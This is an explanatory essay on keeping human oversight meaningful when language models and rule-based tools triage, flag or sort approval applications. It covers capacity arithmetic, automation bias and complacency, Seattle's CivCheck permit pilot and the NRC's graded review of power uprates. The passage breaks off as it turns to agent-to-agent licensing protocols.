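# Human oversight of AI-assisted approvals when no one can review every application

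## How approvals at scale work, and what language-model triage changes

In an approval process, an authority decides whether someone may do something that requires permission, such as putting up a building, discharging waste, selling a medicine or entering a country. Health insurers use a similar process to decide in advance whether to pay for a treatment. An applicant submits a file, and reviewers, usually subject experts, judge whether it meets the requirements. Many offices now give part of this work to software, and increasingly to language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can write comments on a document. The reviewer then has to supervise the software as well as judge the application. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least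 one person, typically someone with the authority to influence what it does or the effects. How much supervision a reviewer can provide depends first on how the office allocates its reviewers' time.

### The stages of an approval

Environmental permitting in England follows a typical sequence. A company may discuss its proposal with the Environment Agency before applying. Staff then check whether the application is complete. The agency's *Our permitting process* calls an application "duly made" when the agency has all the information it needs to start the assessment. The agency then consults for 20 working days, carries out a technical assessment, prepares a draft decision, considers final representations and announces the result.

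Passing the completeness check is very weak evidence of an application's merits. For new medicines in the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Filing an NDA and receiving an ANDA* (2023) gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to decide whether to "file" an application. Filing means only that the application is complete enough for a substantive review to begin.

Specialists then work in parallel. At the FDA, each member of the review team reviews their own section in full. A medical officer and a statistician take the clinical data, a pharmacologist takes the animal studies, and a supervisor in each discipline reviews the work again. The team has six to ten months. An FDA presentation also lists chemists, clinical pharmacologists and consultants on subjects such as devices, ethics and children's medicine. This is about as thorough as approval gets, yet it does not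 depend on any one person reading the whole file.

Specialists often find that they need more information than the application contains. Under the English rules on the *Grant, variation, transfer and surrender of environmental permits*, the regulator can demand further information on an application it has already accepted as complete. If the applicant does not supply it, the regulator can treat the application as withdrawn and keep the fee. One *Decision Document*, for an installation on which the regulator consulted Horsham District Council, records three information notices issued between 28 January and 14 April 2020, after the regulator had accepted the application as duly made. A completeness check can confirm that the file contains a noise assessment, but a noise specialist has to read the assessment to find out whether it answers the question.

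Appeals are more likely to correct wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals. The grounds listed in the *Environmental permit guidance on the appeal procedure* are for applicants whom the regulator has refused and for applicants or permit holders who object to a condition or a similar decision. Someone wrongly refused therefore has both the motive and the right to appeal, while a wrongful approval satisfies the applicant and may come to light only when something goes wrong. Some offices adopt approve-only automation, a rule that software may grant or advance an application but only a person may refuse it. This protects applicants well, but it means that the software's mistakes are in applicants' favor and will not be found through appeals.

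### Why nobody reads every file

An office with ten reviewers, each with 1,500 hours a year for reading applications, has 15,000 hours in total. If it receives 10,000 applications, it can spend 90 minutes on each. If applications double and staffing stays the same, that falls to 45 minutes. All disciplines share this time, so when an application needs three specialists, each has 30 minutes in the first case and 15 in the second.

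*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the constraint generally as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the reviewer time each item takes at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available. If a proper reading in the office above takes three hours, the work needs 30,000 hours and the office has half of them. Reviewers must then skip some files or skim many, and either way they catch fewer errors. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity, when a promotion cuts the hours they have for each application.

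An office can absorb a brief surge in applications, but Naito argues that when volume persistently exceeds capacity, review becomes nominal, with reviewers approving applications after little examination while the office keeps reporting its throughput and seems unchanged from outside. An earlier version of the argument, in Naito's *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), borrows M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a reviewer who takes the blame for a system without really controlling it. The argument depends on three conditions: people or organisations, not the software, answer for errors; review capacity is limited and grows slowly; and anyone may submit, so the volume of submissions can easily increase.

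Language models directly affect the last condition because they make applications easier to write. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Hiring gives only temporary relief from this kind of growth. Naito calculates that if the load grows 30% a year, a one-time doubling of capacity would absorb 2.6 years of growth.

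Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and its condition that anyone can submit with little effort or expense fits some approvals much better than others. A patent applicant needs little beyond a draft and the fees, while a building permit is useful only to someone with a site and the money to build on it. For building permits, easily produced text seems more likely to lengthen files than to multiply them. That raises L and leaves V roughly unchanged, so the office still runs out of hours, but more slowly.

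Reviewers can use the same technology. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a mathematical treatment of journal peer review, concludes that AI shortens review only if the capacity it adds and the submissions it screens out together outweigh the extra human work from the submissions it induces. If a model cut the average reading time in the office above from 90 minutes to 60, the ten reviewers could handle 15,000 files. At 20,000 files, they would be 5,000 hours short. Harmful approvals can also increase even if the error rate falls. In an example from Naito, AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, and harmful approvals rise by half.

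### Four jobs for a language model

Triage means sorting applications, or parts of them, so that some get more human attention than others. People also use the word loosely for almost any software in an approvals office. A language model can do four different jobs in such an office, and its mistakes show up differently in each.

Checking completeness is the most modest use of the model, which compares the file with a list of required documents. If it wrongly reports a document missing, the applicant will write back to correct it. If it wrongly passes an incomplete file, a specialist will notice the gap later, provided one still opens the file.

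Triage, in the strict sense, means sorting files by depth of review. In graded review, an office gives different parts of an application different depths of scrutiny according to risk or novelty. Sorting mistakes tend to go unnoticed, because a risky file in the light-touch pile gets the kind of reading least likely to reveal that it doesn't belong there.

Flagging defects is more specific, because a flag is the software's mark on a particular point in a file that may be wrong or need expert attention. An unflagged file is one in which the software marked no problem. Accuracy is the share of the software's checks that it gets right, while coverage is the share of the problems a careful reviewer would find that the software can detect. Software that performs ten checks without a mistake has perfect accuracy, but its coverage is only 10% if a careful reviewer would look for a hundred equally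 common problems. A reviewer needs to know the accuracy to decide whether to believe a flag. Accuracy is nearly useless for deciding whether to give an unflagged file less scrutiny, and for that the reviewer needs to know the coverage.

When a model drafts findings, it summarizes the evidence or assesses whether the proposal complies, and the reviewer edits and signs the draft. The draft has the same form as the reviewer's own work. Nothing in it marks which points are doubtful or shows that the model left out a fact.

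### Bias, complacency and meaningful oversight

Research on aviation and other monitoring work, much of it older than language models, describes two ways human reviewers can fail. Automation bias is following a machine's recommendation despite evidence that should have led to a different decision. Automation complacency is checking less carefully because a system is usually right, and so missing what it omits. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses "automation bias" for both kinds of error, dividing them into "commission" errors (complying with wrong advice) and "omission" errors (missing a problem because no alert appeared). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes users who act on incorrect advice and users who overlook what a system fails to flag. For approvals, keeping the terms separate is more helpful because bias affects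 flagged files and drafts, while complacency affects everything the software left unmarked.

In their 2010 review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found that both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Complacency occurred chiefly when other tasks competed for people's attention, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected teams, and training and instructions did not prevent it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. All three conditions are present in a permit office with a backlog.

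Meaningful oversight is review by someone with the evidence, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, who sometimes does. Sterz and colleagues, who treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, reach a similar place by asking when a person can be relied on to reduce a risk. Their answer has four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A button that nobody acts on is a "pseudo-option".
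- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course and carry it through, which includes being able to keep their attention on the task.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

A reviewer may have full legal authority to refuse an application and still lack epistemic access if they have no time to read the appendix that contains the problem. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study with similar time pressure, in which subject experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the system's particular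 weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases, which is triage by hand. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but as Naito observes, such mandates do not specify how review capacity should keep pace with volume.

The words "who sometimes does" add a test of behaviour. The override rate is how often reviewers reject or change what the software proposed. If they never did so over thousands of files, the software's quality alone would be hard to accept as the explanation. But a rate above zero is weaker evidence of careful review than it seems, because reviewers can diligently correct flags while ignoring every unflagged file.

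### The case for triage and the case against

Supporters of triage argue that an office that gives every file an hour and a half is also allocating limited staff time, and probably doing it badly, since easy files get more time than they need and hard files get too little. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) treats this allocation as an optimisation problem. Let g(x) be the algorithm's expected error on case x, and f(x, k) the human error on the same case after k units of effort. The planner chooses which cases to leave to the algorithm and how much effort to spend on each of the others, to minimise total error within a fixed budget of human effort. In the simplest version, the planner ranks cases by how much the expected human error exceeds the algorithm's, and automates those with the largest difference first.

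One study tested triage on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. The error rate was roughly 5.5% for doctors alone, 4% for the algorithm alone, and about 3.5% with the best division of cases between them. Dividing the cases helped for two reasons. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images and far more than average on a small set, which could go to people. Automating the easy cases also freed doctors, so that several could look at each hard one. People who hold this view think that refusing to triage wastes scarce expertise on files that don't need it.

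However, the doctors in these data had graded the photographs independently. In the formula, human error depends on the case and the effort spent on it. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that when people can also see the algorithm's prediction, its effect on their error rate is difficult to model in advance. Critics focus on this effect. If reviewers concentrate on flagged files, they make more errors on exactly the files that the software marked as fine, and an allocation that was calculated to be optimal may not be.

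Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue more broadly that the savings promised by language models are "achievable only to the extent that human oversight is relaxed". They write about policing but expect the same failure in other public services. A purpose-built tool, they say, produces a score with a known error rate, and the human adds context and professional judgment. A language model that summarises or assesses a file does the analyst's own job. To find an error, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or derive it independently, and so must repeat the work the model was supposed to save. They recommend pausing operational use in policing until there are evaluations suited to the particular tasks.

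This argument seems right about drafts but too strong about flags. If the software flags a staircase on sheet 14 as narrower than the building code allows, a reviewer can confirm in a minute what might have taken an hour to find in the drawings, and so saves time without giving up any judgment. The argument does apply fully to unflagged files, because confirming that nothing is wrong with a file requires reading all of it. Better software may even make this problem worse. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from Knowledge at Wharton, argues that reliable AI worsens the economic incentives for oversight, so much that some organisations may prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The two camps therefore disagree largely about what reviewers do with unflagged files, and how much that matters depends on the software's coverage.

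### A worked example with invented numbers

In this invented example, an office receives 10,000 files, 500 of them defective. Reviewers working without software find 60% of the defects, or 300. The office then introduces a model that flags 400 of the defective files and, mistakenly, 950 sound ones. Reviewers concentrate on these 1,350 flagged files and find 90% of the defects in them, or 360. The 8,650 unflagged files contain the other 100 defects. Careful reviewers find 70 of those, complacent ones find 20, and reviewers who have stopped looking find none.

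| Arrangement | Found in flagged files | Found in unflagged files | Total found, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | – | – | 300 |
| Model flags 400 defects, careful reviewers | 360 | 70 | 430 |
| Model flags 400 defects, complacent reviewers | 360 | 20 | 380 |
| Model flags 400 defects, nobody reads unflagged files | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| Model flags 300 defects, complacent reviewers | 270 | 40 | 310 |
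| Model flags 300 defects, nobody reads unflagged files | 270 | 0 | 270 |

If reviewers catch 90% of the defects the software flags but never open an unflagged file, triage still beats unaided review when coverage is 80%. Complacency alone therefore doesn't make triage worse than unaided review. At 60% coverage, these reviewers catch only 270 of the 500 defects, and triage loses. Triage matches the unaided catch rate of 60% when coverage is two-thirds, or about 333 defects. Below that level, reviewers must also find defects in the unflagged files to break even. If the software flags 300 defects, they must find at least 30 of the other 200.

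The figure of 70 for careful reviewers is on the high side. Unaided reviewers found only 60% of defects with an hour and a half per file, and any extra time spent on flagged files leaves less for the others. If each flagged file takes four hours, the ten reviewers have about 67 minutes for each unflagged one, and the defects in those files may well be harder to find, since the software missed them. The figure for complacent reviewers is closer to what has been observed. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, medical students using a simulated prescribing system missed the error in 77.8% of scenarios when the alerts failed to mark it, compared with 49.1% when they had no alerts.

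The office also wouldn't notice which row of the table it was in. In all three versions with 400 flagged defects, it sees reviewers confirm 360 of them, and the 70 defects that separate 430 from 360 are in approved files that nobody complains about. Only one unflagged file in 87 is defective, so at 67 minutes per file, a reviewer would read for nearly a hundred hours for each defect present. A careful reviewer and an idle one would therefore produce almost identical paperwork. To tell them apart, the office has to fully review a random selection of decided files again (a quality sample) or add known defects to the files under review to see whether reviewers catch them (planted errors).

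Counting defects also ignores the differences between them. The 200 that unaided reviewers miss probably have a mix of causes, such as fatigue, unfamiliar engineering and bad luck. The software's misses are more likely to share a cause, such as a type of drawing it cannot interpret. If nobody reads the unflagged files, that kind of defect gets through every time, and applicants may learn which kind it is. An office could go from finding 300 defects to finding 360 and still approve less safe designs, if the 140 it missed included the ones that cause fires.

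### When two stages share the same flags

Many offices add a second reader, as the FDA does with its supervisory review. If each reader misses 20% of defects, and their misses are independent, then 4% of defects (0.2 × 0.2) get past both, or 20 out of 500.

The organisation chart is the same whether the two readers work independently or from the same flags, but the number of defects they miss can differ. If both work from the same flags, the second reader looks in the same places as the first and also misses the defects that the software did not mark. In the worst case, the second stage catches nothing new and the full 20% gets through, which is 100 defects. If the second reader works independently on half the files and follows the flags on the other half, 12% gets through.

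Replacing the second person with a second model does not restore independence. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals, some by human reviewers and some by AI. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. These figures may not carry over to defects in permit applications. The scientists' judgments also support combining human and AI reviewers, since about a quarter of the AI criticisms had no similar human counterpart. A model and a person can each catch problems the other misses, as long as the person reads the application before seeing the model's flags.

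## Seattle's test of AI checks on building-permit applications

From March to October 2025, Seattle's innovation team and its Department of Construction and Inspections compared CivCheck, an AI tool for checking permit applications, with the city's own permit staff on the same real applications. The trial ran outside the live permit system. Clariti, a larger maker of permitting systems, has since bought the company behind CivCheck. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, published in June 2026, gives enough detail to work out both how often the software was right and how much it missed.

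The city auditors Alderson, Scoggin and Jones (2023) report in *City’s Construction Permitting Needs More Customer Focus and Consistency* that the department issued about 8,800 construction permits in 2022. Applications pass through two stages. At intake, staff check that the file is complete. In plan review, several teams compare the design with the zoning rules and the building code. At either stage, staff can return the file for the applicant to correct and resubmit. Each round, called a review cycle, takes about a month. A typical small housing project needs 2.6 cycles at intake and 3.7 in plan review.

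CivCheck uses AI to convert drawings and forms into structured data. It then applies fixed rules to check, for instance, whether a stairway is wide enough or a required survey is in the file. Because fixed rules determine the result, the tool is easier to audit than a language model that writes its own assessment. It can still misread a drawing or apply a rule that is too crude. For the trial, the company set up 34 completeness checks and 67 compliance checks, all for townhouses, single-family houses and similar small dwellings.

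### What the 87% and the 92% measured

The city reported that the completeness checks were 87% accurate and the compliance checks 92% accurate. The two figures measure different things.

The completeness test used 29 applications that had recently been through intake. Staff had recorded 90 reasons for sending them back. CivCheck had no check for 35 of these. It found 48 of the other 55, a detection rate of 87%. Across all 90, the rate was 53%.

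The AI raised only four flags that staff had not, all for a missing topographic survey. The rules normally require the survey, but staff had waived it at their discretion. One of the sites had steep slopes, but the work was entirely inside an existing basement, and the intake staff checked with the geotechnical team before deciding the slopes didn't matter.

For compliance, the trial used 57 applications that were already in plan review. Staff carried out their normal zoning and building-code reviews, then opened CivCheck and looked at its pass or fail on each check, 1,262 in all. The tool's verdict matched the reviewer's final decision in 91.7% of them. In 6.4%, or about 81 checks, the tool passed something that the reviewer wanted corrected. In 1.9%, or about 24, it flagged something that the reviewer approved. (The city's report labels the missed corrections "false positives" and the unnecessary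 flags "false negatives", the reverse of what most readers would expect of a tool that looks for problems.)

False flags were evidently not the tool's main weakness. The 6.4% rate of missed corrections is harder to judge because it is a share of all checks, most of which probably needed no correction. The report does not give the number of checks on which reviewers wanted a correction. If it was 200, the tool missed 81 of them, or about 40%, and a tool that passed everything would have scored 84%.

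There are other reasons to treat the 92% as approximate. Reviewers commented on 86 checks, and the city assumed they agreed with the other 1,176. But a 91.7% match with final decisions implies about 105 disagreements, so reviewers apparently let at least 19 pass without comment. CivCheck's staff also adjusted the checks during the trial to fit the reviewers' interpretations, and the report describes no test of the adjusted version on new files. Both tests also compared the software's results with what city staff had found, so a defect that both the staff and the software missed counts as a success.

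### How a tool can be right 92% of the time and miss most problems

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful reviewer would find ten problems in an application. The software runs 25 checks, which cover four of the ten problems. It flags three of the four and misses the other. It also wrongly flags one of the 21 points that are fine. It therefore gets 23 of 25 checks right, an accuracy of 92%, but finds only three of the ten problems.

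Even with perfect accuracy, the AI checks would find only four. Finding the other six would require more checks, which are difficult to write. The building codes contain thousands of requirements, some of them too complex to automate easily, according to the City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026). The trial's 67 compliance checks covered smoke alarms, stair widths and escape windows quite well, but only two were labelled "structural".

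### Why a partial list of corrections may save no time

The city had hoped that applicants who fixed their errors before submitting would need fewer review cycles. If an application has ten errors and the software flags nine, the applicant can fix those nine before submitting, but the reviewer will find the tenth and send the file back for another cycle. The reviewer writes a much shorter letter, but the applicant still waits about another month. To remove that cycle, the software has to flag every correction the reviewer would have asked for.

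This condition is much easier to meet when the list is short. If software has a 90% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, it will catch every error on a list of two 81% of the time, but on a list of ten only 35% of the time. Intake lists in Seattle were short. The 29 applications went through about 45 rejected rounds in total, with an average of two reasons per round. The short lists probably explain why the city's model showed a real gain at intake even though the tool caught only 53% of the problems.

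| | Actual | Modelled, narrower checks | Modelled, broader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake, median days | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| Intake, average cycles | 2.55 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Plan review, median days | 161 | 146 | 117 |
| Plan review, median correction cycles | 3.72 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

These savings are estimates. The city used the history of past projects to calculate how many days applicants would have saved if they had fixed every error the tool caught. The narrower intake case is based on what CivCheck found in the 29 files, while the broader one assumes it could perform every check staff make at intake. For plan review, the city assumed that the tool would remove one zoning review and one building-code review in the narrower case, and one review by every team in the broader case. The plan-review rows therefore show how much time removing those reviews would save, but not whether CivCheck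 can remove them.

Plan review is also hard to speed up because about six teams work in parallel, and each cycle lasts as long as the slowest team takes. Fixing every zoning error beforehand saves no calendar time if the drainage team still sends the file back. So the city recommended a live, opt-in pilot of only the completeness checks, which it estimated could save up to 46 days. Clariti's *How Seattle is Using AI to Address the Root Cause* advertises a projected saving of 81 days per permit at intake, which is longer than the median intake now takes.

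### Putting the tool on the applicant's side

Seattle intended CivCheck for applicants. An architect would run the drawings through it, fix what it flagged and submit them, and city staff would then review the file as they do now. This helps oversight because reviewers don't see the tool's flags and so can't be misled by a wrong one. Mistaken flags take up applicants' time instead of reviewers', and reviewers still look for problems the tool misses.

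The city interviewed 20 applicants, including architects, developers, homeowners and small-business owners, and found broad support for the tool but also concern that it could become another hurdle. Several wanted it to be optional, and one architect wanted a person to be able to override it in unusual cases. They saw a demonstration with the AI switched off and did not see the compliance checks, so their support was for the concept. City staff used the working version, and 71% of the 14 who answered a survey had a better opinion of AI afterwards, though structural reviewers doubted that it could assess complex engineering.

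The trial could not show whether reviewers would check applications as carefully after seeing the tool's verdicts, because staff finished their own compliance reviews first. That order allowed a fair comparison, but in daily use it would be reversed, and reviewers would open files that the tool had already passed. In a focus group, some staff warned that applicants might treat a checklist as a substitute for the code, and that reviewers might check only the items on it.

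A reviewer can become complacent only if they know or assume that the application has passed the AI check. Seattle's report recommends an optional link that would send a "passed" application and its data from CivCheck into the permit system that staff use. In Honolulu, plans that clear CivCheck already carry a watermark and an identification number visible to staff, according to the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1* (2026). The department tells applicants that the pre-check does not replace official review. Mayor Rick Blangiardi was less careful when he told the local news outlet Civil Beat (2025) that with the new technology "everything is solid before it gets to a human review".

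A reviewer who believed that would rely most on the tool where it is weakest, because the applicant has already removed the errors the software can detect and those left are mainly ones it can't. A watermark on the plans does not show that the software measured a stairway but never considered a beam. Applicant-side checking seems to remove most of the risk of automation bias but not the risk of complacency, which now applies to the whole file. An office could reduce that risk with little effort by not telling its reviewers that the plans had passed, or by giving them a list of everything the tool did not check.

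### Denver, Louisville and Honolulu

Denver has bought the same product for the same purpose. Stateline's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* reports that the city council approved a five-year contract for about $4.6 million in March 2026. Denver accepts about 37% of applications in the first round and wants to reach 80%. Flor Alvidrez, the only council member to vote against the contract, cited the inaccuracy of AI systems and local architects' doubts that the tool could handle complicated zoning. Human reviewers still evaluate the plans, but there may be fewer of them. The city's planning department cut 59 budgeted positions for 2026, leaving 251, according to PYMNTS's *AI Tackles the Paperwork Problem Blocking America’s Housing Permits*. The article does not attribute the cut to CivCheck, but human review can change when reviewers have fewer hours, even if the rules stay the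 same.

Louisville is at an earlier stage, with a small group of builders testing a system that uses property and mapping data to flag missing information before a reviewer gets the file. The mayor's press secretary told Stateline that early testing pointed to a cut of 50% or more in "avoidable" resubmissions. Without a definition of "avoidable", it is hard to tell how much total resubmissions would fall.

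Honolulu has tried CivCheck with both applicants and reviewers. In a pilot that began in 2023, the tool showed reviewers the relevant regulations and suggested whether the plans complied, but reviewers made the decision. Average review time fell from between 60 and 90 minutes per application to between 15 and 20, according to Route Fifty's *How tech sped up Honolulu’s housing permits* (2025). The article gives no figures on whether reviewers still found as many problems, so the shorter times could reflect efficiency or complacency. Civil Beat found that the median time to obtain a permit in 2024 was the longest on record, even though the average code review for residential plans had fallen to nine days.

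Honolulu launched the applicant-side version in December 2025. The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck* reports that applications that had used the tool averaged 7.7 corrections, against 23.5 for others. They took 32.5 days instead of 73, and 1.4 review cycles instead of 3.4. These differences are large, but they come from only 19 permits in one group and 17 in the other. Civil Beat described the CivCheck projects as a selected group and could not verify the department's analysis. The 32.5 days are counted from when a file leaves CivCheck, so they exclude the time applicants spend getting their files through the software's checks.

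Corrections may have fallen because applicants fixed two-thirds of their errors beforehand, as the city believes. But they would also fall if reviewers checked watermarked plans less carefully. The first explanation probably accounts for more of the drop, since the tool is meant to remove errors. Checking a sample of the approved plans for missed errors would distinguish between the two.

CivCheck became compulsory for most residential projects in Honolulu on 1 September 2026, and the department now rejects eligible applications that have not been through it. Later that month, Caires (2026) reported in *Honolulu building permit backlog grows despite AI processing tools* that applications had risen 34% since the city introduced its new permit system, HNL Build, in 2025. The pre-check had been compulsory for only three weeks, which is too short for the backlog to count against it. But the backlog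 means that reviewers are short of time as they receive their first large number of watermarked plans, and HNL Build allows staff to skip some review stages.

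## Sorting nuclear power applications by depth of review

Seattle wanted software to check plans before its reviewers opened them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear power plants, has instead tried using a language model to propose how closely specialists should read each part of an application. These applications ask for permission to run existing reactors at higher power.

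### How the NRC reviews a power uprate

A reactor's licence sets the maximum power at which it may run, and a power uprate raises that limit. Much of a plant's safety analysis assumes a particular power level, so a change can affect systems all over the plant. The NRC's *Power Uprate Process* (2019), an internal instruction, distinguishes three types:

- A measurement uprate adds less than 2%. The operator measures the flow of feedwater more precisely and so needs a smaller allowance for error.
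- A stretch uprate typically goes up to 7%, within the plant's original design capacity, and mostly requires new instrument settings.
- An extended uprate can reach 20% and requires major changes to equipment such as turbines, pumps and generators.

The NRC has approved 172 power uprates since 1977 and expects applications for 30 more reactor units by 2030, according to its *Powering Up*. In May 2024 it set targets of six months for reviewing a measurement uprate, nine for a stretch uprate and twelve for an extended one, according to its *Power Uprate Review Readiness*.

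A project manager coordinates each review. After early discussions, the company submits its application, and staff do an acceptance review to decide whether it is complete enough to assess. In the detailed review, 17 technical branches cover about 120 technical areas, according to NRC branch chief Nakanishi in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*. The specialists draft a safety evaluation, which sets out the staff's findings, and leave gaps where the application does not settle a point. They then send the company requests for additional information on those points and use the answers to finish the evaluation.

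Under the 2019 instruction, the project manager also sends the draft evaluation to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, whenever a stretch or extended uprate would raise the plant's power more than 7% above its original limit.

### What the three bins mean

The NRC now plans to review the 120 areas at different depths. Cusumano's *Graded Approach to Power Uprate Reviews* describes three categories, or bins.

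| Bin | Review | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | The uprate will probably not affect the system's design or operation |
| 2 | Moderate | The uprate affects the system but is unlikely to have a significant impact on nuclear safety |
| 3 | Detailed | The uprate brings significant changes or risks, or leaves little room below a regulatory limit |

Heating and ventilation equipment with no safety role belongs in bin 1, and the safety evaluation might cover all such areas in one table. In bin 2, staff verify that the plant's existing analyses still cover the higher power. If they don't, staff review the system, the analyses or both. Cusumano lists six reasons for putting an area in bin 3: a significant change to a system's design, analysis or operation; high risk significance; a significant change in safety margin; a significant change in defence in depth (the successive layers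 of protection against an accident); results close to regulatory limits; and methods that differ from those the NRC has approved.

The top and bottom of this scale are easy to tell apart, but the middle is harder. Cusumano gives the same examples for bins 2 and 3: some safety-significant support systems, certain reactor and containment areas, and certain accident analyses. Competent engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a loss of margin is "significant".

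Graded review predates the language model. Under the 2019 instruction, a technical branch can decline to review its part of a measurement uprate. The project manager then confirms that the company has addressed each area and concluded that its existing analysis still covers the new power level. If the company has revised the analysis, the branch should do a detailed review. A project manager can apply that rule without specialist knowledge, because the application shows whether the company changed its analysis. Most of the criteria for bin 3, however, require engineering judgment.

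### How SimplifAI sorts an application

The NRC launched its internal chatbot, SimplifAI, in August 2025. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that it runs on an OpenAI model, answers from NRC documents instead of the web, and is voluntary for staff. The agency builds "companions" for particular kinds of work, each with standing instructions for the model, a curated collection of documents and prepared prompts.

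The companion for project managers summarises the plant and the proposed changes, helps prepare the first review meeting and checks whether the application contains the required elements. A second companion, for technical reviewers, compares an application with earlier ones, checks it against questions the NRC has asked before and extracts the relevant terms of the plant's licence. It also supplies templates for the technical evaluation. Nakanishi reported that staff were testing these prompts on current applications.

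The project managers' companion includes the sorting prompt, which refers the model to the graded-approach guidance and instructs it to "create a table and put each numbered technical section" of a sample extended-uprate application into bin 1, 2 or 3. The model must explain each choice and name the criterion it used in a separate column.

With fixed prompts and curated documents, two project managers will ask the same question of the same material, and someone who doubts an answer can trace it to a criterion. But the criteria have been changing. Nakanishi gave his talk on 24 September 2025, according to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. NRC staff presented the guidance as a draft that December (*Public Meeting Schedule*, 2025) and were still proposing revisions the following May (notice for the *Public Meeting to Discuss Power Uprate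 Review Efficiencies*, 2026). The agency would have to repeat any test of the model's sorting once the guidance was final.

The model's listed reasons are easier to check for bin 3 than for bin 1. If the model puts a section in bin 3 because a calculated temperature is close to its limit, a reviewer can look up the two numbers. The reason for putting a section in bin 1 is that nothing important changes, and to confirm that, a specialist has to rule out all six grounds for a detailed review. The model also relies on the company's own description, so if the company has overlooked an effect of the higher power, the section will look like it belongs in bin 1 to anyone who reads only the application.

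### Why a wrong bin differs from a missed defect

A specialist reading the section on cooling might overlook a pump that cannot supply enough water at the higher power. That mistake misses one defect, but putting the section in the wrong bin means it is read less closely, which raises the chance of missing each defect in it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the 120 areas need detailed review and that ten defects are spread evenly among them. A detailed review catches 90% of defects and a minimal one 10%. If every area is in the right bin, the staff will find nine of the ten defects on average. Suppose instead that the software sorts 114 areas correctly, an accuracy of 95%, but puts six of the 20 important ones in bin 1. Those six contain three defects, and a minimal review will find only 0.3 of them on average, so the expected total falls from 9 to 6.6.

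If the same six mistakes had gone the other way, specialists would have spent hours reviewing ventilation ducts but missed nothing extra. The bins therefore need a separate error rate for each direction. Staff are also much more likely to notice these harmless mistakes, since a specialist who gets a trivial section in bin 3 soon sees that there is little to review.

### Who checks the bins

Nakanishi's presentation calls for a "human in the loop" but does not specify who checks the bins or give an error rate for them. The sorting prompt belongs to the project manager's companion. A project manager can confirm that the table is complete and that each reason matches a real criterion, but the branch that knows the system should judge whether a change in margin is significant.

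If the 17 branches spent 15 minutes on each area, checking all 120 areas would take 30 hours in total, or less than two hours per branch. For a review that lasts up to a year, this seems a very good use of time, especially if the specialists choose their own bins before they see the model's.

The agency could also test the model on past uprates, for which it holds the applications, questions and safety evaluations. It could have SimplifAI sort an old application, then count how many of the sections where reviewers had found a serious problem ended up in bin 1. This would measure the dangerous kind of error directly, though imperfectly, because past reviewers missed things too.

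The agency's plans for measuring its AI are more general. In *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, Flanders promises performance indicators under seven headings: productivity, adoption, workforce, data readiness, governance, innovation and public confidence. An error rate for the bins could fit under governance. Without one, a tool that sorted applications quickly but badly could still score well on productivity and adoption.

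The outside experts on the advisory committee may see fewer uprates. *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, a summary of December 2025 talks by NEI, the industry's trade association, reports that NRC staff expect the committee won't need to review most of them. The committee may still review the first applications and any with unique characteristics. Even a committee that reviewed every application would find it hard to notice that an area was in the wrong bin if the safety evaluation covered that area in only one line of a table.

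The case for grading remains strong because it frees specialists to work on the parts that matter most. Cusumano also stresses that the staff must make the same legal findings as before, including reasonable assurance that the change will not endanger public health and safety. Those findings cover the whole uprate, including the bin 1 areas, where the staff will have much less evidence of their own.

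### Software agents on both sides of a review

SimplifAI works inside the NRC, but much of the delay in licensing comes from the formal exchange of questions and answers with the applicant, in which a single cycle typically takes 60 to 90 days. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) proposes handing much of that exchange to software agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out a series of steps. The work comes mainly from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and concerns new reactor designs, not uprates.

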